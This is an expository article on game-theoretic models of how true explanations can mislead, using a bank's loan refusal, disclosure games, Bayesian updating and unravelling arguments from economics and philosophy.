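# When accurate explanations still mislead: game-theoretic accounts

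## The game between an explainer and an explainee

Game-theoretic accounts treat an explanation as a move in a game between an explainer, who knows something about why an event happened, and an explainee, who asked about it and will act on the answer. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Economists have used it since the early 1980s to work out which facts an informed party will disclose to an uninformed one, and philosophers, cognitive scientists and computer scientists have since built related models of explanation. Much of this work bears on how an explainer can mislead while saying only true things. Misleading the explainee here means leaving her with a worse belief or a worse decision than she would have had with no answer. This can happen when the answer is too complex for her to use or has little to do with what she must decide.

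Watson and Floridi give an example of the second problem in *The Explanation Game*. A bank lends to anyone who is white or wealthy and considers nothing else. Local law protects race but not wealth. The bank refuses a loan to Alice, who is poor and Black. When she asks why, the bank says it was because of her finances.

The bank's answer about money is true. The bank turns away only people who are neither white nor wealthy, so it would have lent to Alice if she had been wealthy. But it would also have lent to her if she had been white and had the same amount of money, so "because of your race" is true in the same sense, and it is no harder to understand. Watson and Floridi call the bank's answer disingenuous. Race is the reason that matters to regulators and to Alice, who may want to sue, and the answer about money hides it.

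Asher, Paul and Russell (2020) describe much the same case in *Fair and Adequate Explanations*. A woman who earns €50,000 learns from her bank that she would have got her loan if she earned €100,000. This can be true even if a man on €50,000 would have got it. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposes explaining automated decisions with statements of this form, and acknowledges that several of them can be true of a single refusal. American credit law seems to address this problem. According to *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019), a lender must state its specific reasons for a refusal, giving no more than four and leaving out no principal one. Watson and Floridi's bank has only two reasons to give, so it would appear to break this rule by omitting one. But detecting the omission would require examining how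 the bank decides, which Alice cannot do.

### What "because" claims

The reading of "because" used so far is the but-for test, under which Y caused X if X would not have happened without Y. This fits the philosopher James Woodward's view that a good explanation lets the hearer answer what-if questions about how the outcome would have differed had some condition been different. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) builds this into the meaning of the word. In its model, "X because Y" is true exactly when Y is an actual cause of X.

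Alice does not know the bank's rule. Suppose she has narrowed it down to four candidates, each of which would have led the bank to refuse her.

| The bank lends to | Would more money have changed the decision? | Would being white have changed it? |
|---|---|---|
| anyone wealthy | yes | no |
| anyone white | no | yes |
| anyone white or wealthy (the true rule) | yes | yes |
| only people both white and wealthy | no | no |

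The bottom row shows a known weakness of the but-for test. A bank that requires both conditions has two reasons to refuse Alice, and removing only one would not have helped her. Taken strictly, the test implies that neither her race nor her poverty caused the refusal, which is hard to accept. Philosophers have proposed several repairs for such cases of overdetermination, and Harding and colleagues accept any that counts both factors as causes. The simple test is enough for the bank Alice is actually dealing with.

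A but-for claim describes the effect of one change with everything else held fixed, but people tend to read it more broadly. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old applicant with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account, whose bank suggests raising the balance to $14,000. She starts saving and assumes that the advice will still be good when she is two years older. But the bank's statement was about a 32-year-old, and in the paper's example it does not hold when her other circumstances change.

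Claims about race raise a further objection. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) cautions against asking what would have happened to a particular woman had she not been Latina. The question assumes that her race could differ while everything else about her stayed the same, which is doubtful. This objection seems serious for claims about people, but it has less force for claims about a lending rule that takes race as an input, because an analyst can change that input and see what the rule returns. The problem returns when the rule uses a postcode that correlates with race. Watson and Floridi point out that changing Alice's race would then leave the output the same, unless the analyst also models how race affects where people live.

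In practice the lending rule may be a machine-learning model, which is a rule that a program has fitted to past cases and that maps inputs (income, age, postcode) to outputs (lend, refuse). Such a model can contain many millions of numbers, too many for anyone to read and understand, but it is still easy to test. Watson and Floridi stress that a fitted model returns an output for any well-formed input, normally returns the same output for the same input, and usually takes little time or computation to run. Somebody with access to the model could therefore determine each yes and no in the table by changing one entry on Alice's form and running the model again. The explanandum, the fact to be explained, is the model's output, not whether Alice would have repaid the loan.

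### Beliefs, actions and payoffs

The exchange between Alice and the bank can be modeled as a game whose players are the bank (the explainer) and Alice (the explainee). The state of the world is what the explainer knows and the explainee does not, which here is the row of the table that describes the bank. The bank chooses one of the statements available to it. Alice starts with a probability for each state, revises these beliefs when she hears the statement, and then chooses an action, either suing or not suing. Payoffs are numbers that record how good each action is for each player in each state. Asher and colleagues add that the explainer also has to form a view of the explainee, since what will resolve her puzzle depends on what she believed when she asked.

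Watson and Floridi attach payoffs to Alice's decision whether to sue, but their paper also has a simpler example, in which Jones is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it has a payoff of 1 if it rains and −1 if it stays dry, because the umbrella is heavy. Leaving it at home has a payoff of −2 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. The expected utility of an action is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by the probability of the state in which Jones would receive it. If Jones thinks the chance of rain is 50 per cent, carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 0 = −1, so he should carry it. If he lowers his estimate to 10 per cent, the expected utilities are −0.8 and −0.2, so he should leave it at home. The two options have equal expected utility when the chance of rain is 25 per cent.

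How does Jones get from one half to 10 per cent? In the paper he sees a weather report with that figure in it. Suppose instead that he hears a forecaster say "dry", and knows that she says this before 90 per cent of dry days and before 10 per cent of wet ones. Bayes' rule gives his new belief:

P(state | statement) = P(statement | state) × P(state) ÷ P(statement)

The vertical bar means "given". For rain, the top of the fraction is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The forecaster says "dry" with an overall probability of 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5. Dividing 0.05 by 0.5 gives 0.10.

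The important term is P(statement | state), the probability that the speaker would make this statement if that state were the true one. Jones could estimate it from a track record, but Alice has none for her bank, so she has to rely on some theory of why banks say what they say.

### Talk and evidence

Part of that theory concerns whether the bank could get away with a lie. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, review what happens when nobody can check a statement and making it does not itself affect the speaker's payoff. In their example, a company called Rayco has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and wants to give Sally the job that suits her ability. Sally knows her ability, but Rayco does not. Rayco gains 1 by putting an able Sally in the demanding job, 3 by putting a less able Sally in the undemanding one, and nothing from a mismatch. If it thinks high and low ability are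 equally likely, it expects 0.5 from offering the demanding job and 1.5 from offering the undemanding one, so without further information it offers the undemanding one. If Sally also does best in the job that suits her, she tells Rayco how able she is, and Rayco can believe her because a lie would land her in the wrong job. If the demanding job pays so well that she wants it regardless, she will claim high ability either way, and Rayco learns nothing from the claim. How much a listener can learn from uncheckable statements therefore depends on how far the two sides' interests agree.

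Other statements come with proof. A student card proves that a cinema-goer is a student, and a company cannot easily make up audited accounts. In a disclosure game, also called a persuasion game, the informed party may withhold facts or be vague about them but cannot say anything false. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) applies such games to markets, where sellers decide which verifiable facts to show buyers.

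The bank's reply to Alice falls between the two. She cannot run the lending model herself, so to her the reply may be mere talk. But a regulator with access to the model could test the reply quickly, and a bank that expects such a test has good reason not to say anything false. Banks may still lie, but that is a different and more familiar problem. The puzzle here is that the bank can harm Alice without lying, so it makes sense to assume that its statements are always accurate and that it chooses only which accurate statement to make.

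### Three ways to hear the bank's answer

What Alice learns from "because of your finances" now depends on how she fills in that term in Bayes' rule.

A literal explainee updates only on the content of what the bank said. She rules out every lending rule in the table under which the statement would be false. Two rules remain: the bank lends to anyone wealthy, or it lends to anyone white or wealthy. Race plays no part in the first rule but decides her case under the second, and the bank's answer doesn't help her choose between them. Harding and colleagues start their model from this kind of listener, who keeps only the situations in which the statement is true and doesn't change their relative probabilities.

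A trusting explainee goes further and asks why the bank chose this statement over others, assuming that it chose with her interests in mind. She reasons that a helpful bank would have told her if it knew race had played a part, since she would need to know that before deciding whether to sue. Because the bank mentioned only money, she concludes that race played no part and decides not to sue. The bank's statement was true, but her reasoning about why the bank made it led her to a false belief.

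Alice's reasoning can work well, as an example from Harding and colleagues shows. A man arrives late to meet two friends and finds one of them cross with him. He knows that his lateness is part of the reason, but he also forgot this friend's birthday the week before and wonders whether to apologise for that too. He asks the other friend, who replies, "because you were late". He already knew this, but he can infer from the reply that the birthday was not a reason, because a friend who knew that it was would have said so. The listener in their account reasons about a speaker who is fully informed and perfectly cooperative, and they conjecture that ordinary listeners reason only about this far. They leave speakers who have their own goals to future work. Alice's bank is such a speaker, so she is misled when she reasons as the latecomer does.

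A sceptical explainee also reasons from the choice of statement, but she considers the bank's interests. Farrell and Rabin put her question as "Why would she want me to think that?" The bank wants to avoid a lawsuit, so it would cite her finances even if it lent to anyone white or wealthy, just as it would if it cared only about wealth. The explanation therefore doesn't help her tell which rule the bank uses, and she is left with the same two rules as the literal explainee, though for a different reason. It is unclear how many real applicants reason this way, and Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to question each other's statements less than game theory suggests they should.

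The sceptic can also consider what the bank left out. A bank that had never looked at race could have said so, and could perhaps have proved it by letting someone rerun its model with only the race entry changed. This bank offered no such proof, but how much she can infer from that depends on whether she knows what the bank was able to show her.

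## What it means for an accurate statement to mislead

The reply leaves a trusting Alice with a false belief about her bank, but it can also make a literal Alice less confident of something true. Suppose she starts by giving each of the four lending rules a probability of 25 per cent. Three of them take race into account, so she is 75 per cent confident that race counts at this bank. The reply leaves two rules, the true one, which takes race into account, and the rule of lending to anyone wealthy, which does not. She now gives each a probability of 50 per cent, so her confidence that race counts drops to 50 per cent even though her probability for the true rule has doubled.

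Suppose that suing is worth 1 to her if race counts and −2 if it does not, and that not suing is worth 0. Before the reply, suing had an expected utility of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−2) = 0.25, so she would have sued. Afterwards it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, so she does not sue. Race does count at this bank, so the reply leaves her with a payoff of 0 instead of 1, although it was true and she inferred nothing beyond what it said.

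Whether the bank misled her depends on which of at least four tests one applies. The credence test compares her credence in the truth (the probability she gives it) before and after the statement. Under the false-belief test, a statement misleads her if it leads her to believe something false that the statement does not entail. The decision test compares what she gets by acting on the statement with what she would have got without it, given the true state of the world. The understanding test compares how well she understands what is being explained before and after the statement.

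The reply misleads a trusting Alice on the credence, false-belief and decision tests. A literal Alice makes a worse decision but forms no new false belief. The credence test gives two answers for her, because her credence in the exact rule went up while her credence that race counts went down. Neither credence is the right one to test in general, but the second seems to matter more here because she is deciding whether to sue over race.

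A false belief can also turn out to be harmless. Suppose Jones is about to leave his umbrella at home when someone correctly tells him that the pavement is wet. He concludes that it has been raining and takes the umbrella, but the pavement is wet because a neighbour has been washing a car. If it rains later, the statement will have led him to a better decision even though it gave him a false belief.

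### Measuring understanding

Cope and McBurney (2021), in *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness*, give an explainee's understanding of something a number from 0 up to (but not reaching) 1. An explanation's effectiveness is her understanding afterwards minus her understanding before. They write understanding, κ, as a product:

κ = κ̂ × c × φ × Υ × I ÷ K

| Factor | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
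| κ̂ | whether she reports that she understands | 0 or 1 |
| c (compression) | how concisely she stores what she knows about the explanandum | above 0, up to 1 |
| φ (integration) | how far that knowledge also serves her in other matters | 0 to just under 1 |
| Υ (utilisation) | how well she does on tests that require it | 0 to 1 |
| I ÷ K | how much of the information in the explanandum she has | 0 to 1 |

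K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the explanandum, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of it. I is how much shorter that program can be when it can use what the explainee already knows. Compression is the complexity of her relevant knowledge divided by the length at which she stores it, so someone who has memorised a page that she could have reduced to a line gets a low score. Integration is zero if nothing she knows about the subject is useful for anything else.

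For utilisation, Cope and McBurney need a set of fair tests, which they identify using AIXI, a theoretical agent that draws perfect inferences and always takes the best action. A test is fair if AIXI gets the top score when it has both the facts about the thing being explained and the background knowledge of the person receiving the explanation, and scores zero when it lacks either. Simpler tests get more weight.

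Effectiveness lies between −1 and 1, and Cope and McBurney point out that it can be negative. Some invented values show how an accurate statement could have negative effectiveness. An engineer who says she understands a machine has compression 0.8, integration 0.5, utilisation 0.5 and half the information, so her understanding is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1. She then memorises a long and accurate wiring list. Her share of the information rises to 0.9 but her compression falls to 0.2, and if nothing else changes, her understanding falls to 0.045. The list's effectiveness is therefore 0.045 − 0.1 = −0.055. Effectiveness also depends on when one measures it, since an explainer may start well and then add something confusing.

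Nobody can calculate the measure as it stands, because no program can compute K or AIXI in general, so Cope and McBurney call for substitutes. The self-report causes a different problem. An explainee who claims to understand but has no information scores 0, but so does one who says she does not understand, however much she knows. Her score cannot fall, so no answer can have negative effectiveness for her. This seems a serious defect in a test for misleading explanations, because people usually ask for an explanation when they think they do not understand. Alice might say that she does not understand before she asks and then, trusting the bank, say that she does. Her score would probably go up, because she has learned something true about the role of money.

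### Lying, deceiving and withholding

Cope and McBurney define an explanation game as one in which both players try to raise the explainee's understanding, and they leave conflicts of interest to later work. Economists and philosophers who study such conflicts have tried to separate kinds of bad conduct. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, distinguishes lying, deceiving and damaging. Whether a message is a lie depends only on its accepted meaning and the speaker's beliefs. Whether it deceives depends on its effect on the listener's beliefs, and whether it damages her depends on its effect on her payoff. A seller who calls an ordinary product superb lies without deceiving if every buyer discounts the praise. A speaker who knows the exact state but names only a range that contains it may deceive without lying.

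Sobel roughly defines a message as deceptive if another available message would have left the listener closer to the truth. By that standard, the bank deceives a literal Alice, because it could have told her that it lends to anyone white or wealthy. To mislead her, it must also leave her worse off than if she had heard nothing. Sobel considers but rejects using the listener's prior beliefs as the baseline, partly because a speaker might then be unable to avoid deceiving. But that baseline has the advantage of distinguishing misleading someone from failing to inform her. Hearing nothing has to mean that the question never came up, because Alice would learn something from a refusal to answer.

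The philosopher Brian Skyrms defines deception without mentioning intentions or minds. In *Signals*, Skyrms (2008) uses a game in which a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver who sees only the signal chooses an act that affects them both. The players can be monkeys or bacteria. The published version of the book, as quoted by Fallis and Lewis in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, defines a signal as misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. The signal is deception if the sender sends such misinformation systematically and benefits "at the expense of the receiver".

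Fallis and Lewis illustrate one of Skyrms's games with an imaginary animal species that has three equally common types of female. The male cannot see which type he has met and must choose where to mate. The table gives the female's payoff first, then the male's.

| Type of female | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| land-dwelling | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
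| aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Land-dwelling and amphibious females send the same signal, and aquatic females send another. A male who receives the shared signal assigns a probability of one half to each of the first two types. He goes to the beach, where his payoff is 8, because either alternative would give him 5 on average. The female gets 10 instead of the 2 she would have got if he had known her type, and he gets 8 instead of 10. The signal has also raised the probability he assigns to one wrong type from one third to one half. Skyrms therefore counts it as deception and calls it a half-truth.

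Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, disagrees. He argues that the signal truthfully means that the female is one of two types, and that saying less than one knows is not deceiving. "To tell half the truth is not to tell a half-truth," he writes. Fallis and Lewis compare the case to a street performer's game with a ball under one of three cups. A player turns over one cup at random and finds nothing. The probability that the ball is under each remaining cup rises from one third to one half, even for the cup that is empty, but nobody would say that the player now has a worse picture of where the ball is.

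They also show that the definition of misinformation gives odd results when there are three states. Suppose the first state is true, and the probabilities move from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) and then to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Each step counts as misinformation because it raises the probability of one false state, yet the two steps together raise the probability of the true state and lower that of both false ones. Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal misleads only if it makes the probabilities as a whole less accurate. They borrow the phrase "in the dark" for a receiver who merely learns less than he could have. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, raises a different objection to Skyrms's account, that it classes some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive.

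The objections to the original definition seem right, but the replacement has problems too. Fallis and Lewis ask how eliminating a false state could take anyone further from the truth. Alice's case suggests an answer. Both rules she eliminated were false, but both took race into account, so considering them possible had kept her closer to the truth on the question she cared about. An accuracy measure that covers only the full list of rules would not reflect this.

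Mimicry raises another difficulty. Females of one firefly genus imitate the mating signal of another, then eat the males that respond. Once males have adjusted to the mimics, the signal correctly indicates that either a mate or a predator is nearby. Fallis and Lewis accept the awkward conclusion that it then neither misleads nor deceives. In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, they propose a new account of signal content, under which the mimic does mislead the male.

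### Bad luck and the value of information

A literal Alice, having heard the bank's reply, is undecided between two rules. She opens the bank's lending records at random and finds a loan to a Black borrower. Suppose that 20 per cent of borrowers are Black under the true rule, which lends to anyone white or wealthy, and 40 per cent are under the rule that considers only wealth. Her new credence in the true rule is

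0.5 × 0.2 ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.1 ÷ 0.3 = 1/3

The evidence was accurate and she handled it correctly, but her credence in the truth has fallen from one half to one third.

She was unlucky. Under the true rule she had an 80 per cent chance of finding a borrower who was not Black, which would have raised her credence in the truth to 0.4 ÷ 0.7, or about 57 per cent. Weighting the two outcomes by their chances gives an average credence of 0.2 × 0.333 + 0.8 × 0.571 = 0.524, slightly higher than her starting credence. Evidence misleads systematically when this average also falls below the starting credence.

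A sender can also mislead by accident. Fallis and Lewis describe a signal that produces the same fall from one half to one third and gives its sender a payoff of 4. Another signal would have given her 12 and left the receiver's probabilities unchanged, so Fallis and Lewis think the misleading signal may be a mistake. They call a misleading signal deceptive only if its benefit to the sender explains why she sends it. A clerk who cites money because it comes first on his form may therefore mislead Alice without deceiving her.

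Alice had good reason to look at the records even though it turned out badly. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, by her own lights, a person never lowers her expected utility by looking at free evidence before she decides. Ramsey (1990), in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note printed sixty years after his death, proves the same thing. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, set out Good's proof. Someone who decides before looking has to choose one act for every possible finding. Someone who looks first can choose the best act for each finding separately, and that act does at least as well, given the finding, as the single act would have done. Adding up over the findings gives

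Σₚ maxₐ Σₕ Cr(h and p) × a(h) ≥ maxₐ Σₚ Σₕ Cr(h and p) × a(h)

The variable p ranges over the possible findings and h over the states, Cr is her credence, and a(h) is the payoff of act a in state h. The value of information is the expected utility of looking first (the left side) minus the expected utility of deciding at once (the right side).

Without a forecast, Jones carries the umbrella and has an expected payoff of 0. With the forecaster, his expected payoff averages 0.3. Half the time he hears "dry", leaves the umbrella at home and expects −0.2. The other half he hears "wet", carries it and expects 0.8. On five days in a hundred, the forecaster says "dry" before rain and Jones gets −2 instead of 1, but on forty-five dry days he avoids carrying the umbrella.

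The proof needs several conditions:

- The evidence is free, which means that it costs no money, time or opportunity.
- Looking does not affect the facts on which the payoffs depend.
- The person maximises expected utility and has a precise probability for each state.
- She updates by Bayes' rule, and knows beforehand that she will.
- The possible findings exclude one another and cover every case, and she learns which of them is true.

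Philosophers have tested how much the result depends on these assumptions. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends it to evidence that leaves the person unsure of what she observed. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that it does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs, at least under the existing decision theories that seem plausible for such people. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion "clearly false" when stated without restrictions.

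The words "by her own lights" matter at least as much as the conditions, because the theorem concerns what a person expects given her own probabilities, including those for what an explainer would say in each state. If she is wrong about what the explainer would say, she may expect to gain from listening while an observer who knows how the explainer chooses its words can predict that she will lose.

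### What was said, and that someone said it

The Monty Hall problem shows how easily a listener can get these probabilities wrong. A prize is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the prize is, always opens one of the other two doors that has no prize behind it, choosing at random if neither has the prize. He opens door 3 and offers to let her switch to door 2.

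If she updates only on the prize not being behind door 3, she gives the other two doors one half each and sees no reason to switch. But she has also learned that the host opened door 3. He would have done so with probability one half if the prize were behind door 1, and with certainty if it were behind door 2. Multiplying each by the prior of one third gives 1/6 and 1/3, which normalize to one third for door 1 and two thirds for door 2, so she should switch. In the street performer's game, learning that a cup was empty did justify one half each, because the player had picked that cup at random.

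The naive contestant makes a mistake, but the host still raises her credence in the truth from one third to one half, wherever the prize is. She fails to learn everything she could have. A listener who makes the same kind of mistake about a bank can fare worse.

Suppose the bank, not Alice, picks the lending record. It goes through its last ten loans and shows her one to a Black borrower if there is one. If the loans are independent of each other, it will find one with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89 under the true rule and 1 − 0.6¹⁰ = 0.99 under the other rule. The record should therefore lower Alice's credence in the true rule only from 0.50 to 0.47. If she treats it as a random draw, her credence falls to one third, as it did before. This is no longer bad luck, because a bank that follows the true rule can mislead about nine in ten applicants this way.

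Ahmed and Salow argue that true evidence can systematically mislead someone even when nobody has selected it. Their example is an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in 60 directions. A glance tells the observer the hand's position to within one place. If it points to 53, she learns that it points to 52, 53 or 54, which is true, but two of those three numbers are even. Whatever the position, her evidence favours the wrong answer about whether it is odd or even. If a ticket on "odd" or "even" costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins, she will buy the losing one whenever she looks before buying.

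She could escape if she knew which set of three numbers her glance had given her, since the middle number is the true position. But Ahmed and Salow hold that she does not learn this from a glance, though they admit that their account of perception is open to dispute. An explainee who half follows a technical explanation may likewise have learned something true without being able to say exactly what.

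### A true formula that nobody can read

Suppose the bank sends Alice its complete, accurate lending model and she cannot understand it. If her beliefs, plans and understanding do not change, the bank has failed to inform her but has not misled her by any of the four tests. By Sobel's standard, it may still have deceived her if it could have sent a sentence she would have understood.

The formula can mislead her only if something else happens too. For example, she might draw a conclusion from having received it. Suppose she thinks a bank that ignores race would send out its model with probability 0.8, and a bank that considers race would do so with probability 0.4. If her credence that this bank considers race starts at one half, receiving the formula lowers it to one third before she reads it. If both kinds of bank in fact send out their models equally often, her credence should have stayed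 at one half.

Alice might also lose time. If she spends the weeks in which she could have sued trying to work through the model, Good's theorem does not apply, because it assumes that examining the evidence loses her nothing. Or she might read only part of the model, see a column for income and none for race, and not realise that postcode can act as a proxy for race. Each of these outcomes depends on the explainee as well as on the formula, so a document that misleads Alice could still inform her lawyer.

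A sceptical Alice would wonder why the bank sent a model when a sentence would have done. In some disclosure games, this suspicion is enough to force the informed party to reveal everything, through a chain of inferences that economists call unravelling.

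## When accurate statements cannot mislead

Two economists worked out the unravelling argument in papers about selling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers a monopolist who deals with each customer only once, which gives him the strongest reason to mislead them. Grossman concludes that even this seller cannot mislead rational buyers if, as in any disclosure game, he cannot say anything false. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches essentially the same result for a salesman on commission.

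Suppose a product's quality is 1, 2, 3 or 4, each equally likely. The seller knows the quality, can prove it for free, and charges a price equal to the quality the buyer expects. If all sellers stayed silent, the buyer would expect the average quality, 2.5. Sellers with a quality of 3 or 4 would then earn more by proving it. Once they do, only sellers with a 1 or 2 stay silent, so the buyer expects a silent seller's quality to be 1.5. The seller with a 2 now earns more by proving it too. This leaves only the seller with a 1, so the buyer expects a silent seller's quality to be 1, and every seller is paid what his product is worth.

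These are steps in the buyer's reasoning, so the market does not go through them one by one. Grossman stresses that the buyer needs no experience of what sellers of each quality tend to say, because she can work out who would gain from staying silent.

There is also a general proof, which Milgrom gives in a slightly different form. Let v(q) be what a product of quality q is worth to the buyer, and p(q) the price its seller gets after making his best statement. The seller can always prove the product's quality, so p(q) ≥ v(q) for every q. But a buyer who interprets statements correctly pays, on average, what the products are worth, so the averages of p(q) and v(q) are equal. No seller can then get more than his product is worth, because no other seller gets less to offset it.

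Milgrom has to rule out the case in which the buyer ignores everything the salesman says and he therefore says nothing useful. This is an equilibrium in the usual sense, because neither could gain by changing only their own behaviour. Milgrom excludes it by requiring the buyer to act in her own interest after any statement, including one she did not expect, so she cannot ignore proof that the quality is 4.

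### Vague but true statements

Being vague does not help the seller either. In Grossman's example, a seller labels a box "at least six apples". The buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If a seller in the four-quality example says "2 or 4", the buyer concludes that the quality is 2. In each case the buyer assumes the worst that the statement allows. Milgrom calls this "extreme skepticism", and the seller's best response is to reveal everything relevant to the buyer's decision.

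"Worst" here means worst for the explainer. The reply "because of your finances" left a sceptical Alice undecided between a bank that lends to anyone wealthy and one that lends to anyone white or wealthy. She can learn more if any bank that ignores race can prove it for free, and she knows this. A bank that considers only wealth would offer the proof to avoid a lawsuit. Her bank has not offered it, so she correctly concludes that it lends to anyone white or wealthy.

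### The assumptions

The argument relies on six assumptions:

- Someone can check the explainer's statements, so he does not say anything false.
- Statements cost nothing to make or to understand.
- The explainee knows that the explainer is informed.
- She knows what he would like her to believe.
- She draws the sceptical inference, and he expects her to.
- Both of them know which question is at stake.

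If nobody can check sellers' claims, a buyer can learn nothing from them, just as Rayco could learn nothing from Sally when she wanted the demanding job regardless of her ability. A buyer who realises this stays at 2.5, so she is uninformed rather than misled. Grossman suggests that sellers who cannot prove a claim can sometimes guarantee a result instead. A client may be unable to assess a lawyer's record, but he can see whether the lawyer wins, so the lawyer can offer to charge $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss. Similarly, a bank that tells an applicant what balance she needs could promise to lend to her once she reaches it.

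Different problems arise when information is hard to understand. Grossman remarks that a doctor might have to give a patient four years of medical training to explain his work on ulcers. Milgrom shows that if a buyer can take in only a few facts, the seller may report the most favourable ones, and a sceptical buyer will assume that the rest are no better. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* goes further by modelling a manager who chooses how complex to make a disclosure that only some investors can understand.

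### Doubts about the explainer

A seller may stay silent because he has nothing to show. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. One theory depends on investors not knowing whether the manager has any information.

Suppose half of all sellers have no evidence of their product's quality, and that this is equally likely at every quality. Sellers who can prove a 3 or a 4 still do so. Silence now comes from the uninformed half, whose products average 2.5, and from the quarter who know that they have a 1 or a 2. The buyer's estimate after silence is

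(0.5 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 1.5) ÷ 0.75 = 2.17

A seller who could prove a 2 is now better off saying nothing, so unravelling stops before it reaches him. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a similar case, in which a seller's tests are occasionally inconclusive. If he knows the product is poor, he stays silent and hopes buyers will think his test was inconclusive.

The buyer learns less than she could have, but silence does not systematically mislead her. When an informed seller hides a 1 or a 2, her credence in the true quality rises from one quarter to one third. When an uninformed seller has a 3 or a 4, it falls to one sixth. But informed sellers can prove those qualities, so her credence in the true quality still rises on average when it is a 3 or a 4. These results depend on her knowing how common uninformed sellers are.

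In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye uses a related model and finds that firms withhold less when investors are more likely to know whether the firms have information. In *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023) show that when investors are unsure whether the manager is informed, the share price can exceed the cash flows investors should expect. In their model, investors have their own private information, and managers disclose only sufficiently good news.

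The explainee also needs to know what the explainer wants. The owner of a house would like a buyer to think highly of it and a tax assessor to think poorly of it. Suppose a buyer thinks her informant is equally likely to want her estimate to be high or low. He will hide a quality of 1 or 2 if he wants it high, and 3 or 4 if he wants it low. Silence is then equally likely at every quality, so she learns nothing from it and her estimate stays at 2.5.

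Alice does worse when she is confident about the surveyor's motives but wrong. Suppose she believes that he wants her to think poorly of a house, when in fact he gets a commission on the sale. Reasoning sceptically, she takes his silence to mean that he is hiding a quality of 4. If he says nothing about a house of quality 1, she therefore overpays by 3. She would have estimated 2.5 if the question had never come up. A trusting Alice makes a similar mistake when she assumes that the bank wants to help her.

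### Literal explainees and competing informants

Laboratory tests are needed to find out how often people draw the sceptical inference. But suppose a literal buyer never draws it, and instead rules out the qualities that a statement excludes and treats the rest as equally likely. Each seller can then choose the true statement that most raises the buyer's estimate of quality.

| True quality | A best true statement | Her estimate |
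|---|---|---|
| 1 | "It isn't a 2" | 2.67 |
| 2 | "It's at least a 2" | 3.00 |
| 3 | "It's at least a 3" | 3.50 |
| 4 | "It's a 4" | 4.00 |

The buyer pays 3.29 on average for products worth 2.5 on average. Without the statements she would have paid 2.5 each time, so she is worse off at every quality, and every statement is misleading under the decision test. None is misleading under the credence test applied to the exact quality, because her credence in the true quality rises from one quarter to at least one third in every row.

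In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) study a decision-maker who relies on several informants, all able to provide verifiable information. A sophisticated, well-informed decision-maker may not need the informants to compete. Competition is not generally enough to help an unsophisticated one, but it can make sophistication unnecessary if the informants' interests are sufficiently opposed. The condition for full revelation in this model, as Gentzkow and Kamenica describe it, is that in every state some informant wants that state to be known.

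Suppose the seller has a rival who also knows the product's quality and who gains when the literal buyer's estimate is low. If the seller says that a quality-1 product isn't a 2, the rival can prove that it is a 1. The seller can likewise prove the true quality whenever the buyer's estimate is too low. The buyer therefore ends up with the right estimate without having to think about either side's motives. A second informant who also wanted a high estimate would not correct the seller. In Alice's case, a lawyer or campaign group with access to the bank's model might do what the rival does, but she has neither when the bank gives its answer.

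This remedy has limits. Vaccari (2023) notes that a decision-maker can rely on two opposed informants when false statements are prohibitively costly, and studies cases in which they are not. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that extra informants can leave the listener worse off when disclosing evidence is costly, because each informant may disclose less when another might do it instead.

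### Knowing what to ask

In the four-quality example, both sides know that quality is what matters and agree on how to rank it. These conditions can fail in practice. In a footnote, Grossman considers a house buyer who "literally has no idea of what to ask". A house can have so many kinds of defect that a seller would find it very costly to certify that each is absent. The buyer therefore cannot treat the seller's failure to mention the drains as evidence that they are blocked.

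A law that requires sellers to disclose every important defect would let them say nothing about the things that work. But Grossman worries that sellers who fear lawsuits over omissions may disclose so much irrelevant detail that buyers can no longer judge quality from it. He thinks buyers are better off without such a law when disclosing the facts that matter is free, but tells readers to treat this policy conclusion with "extreme caution".

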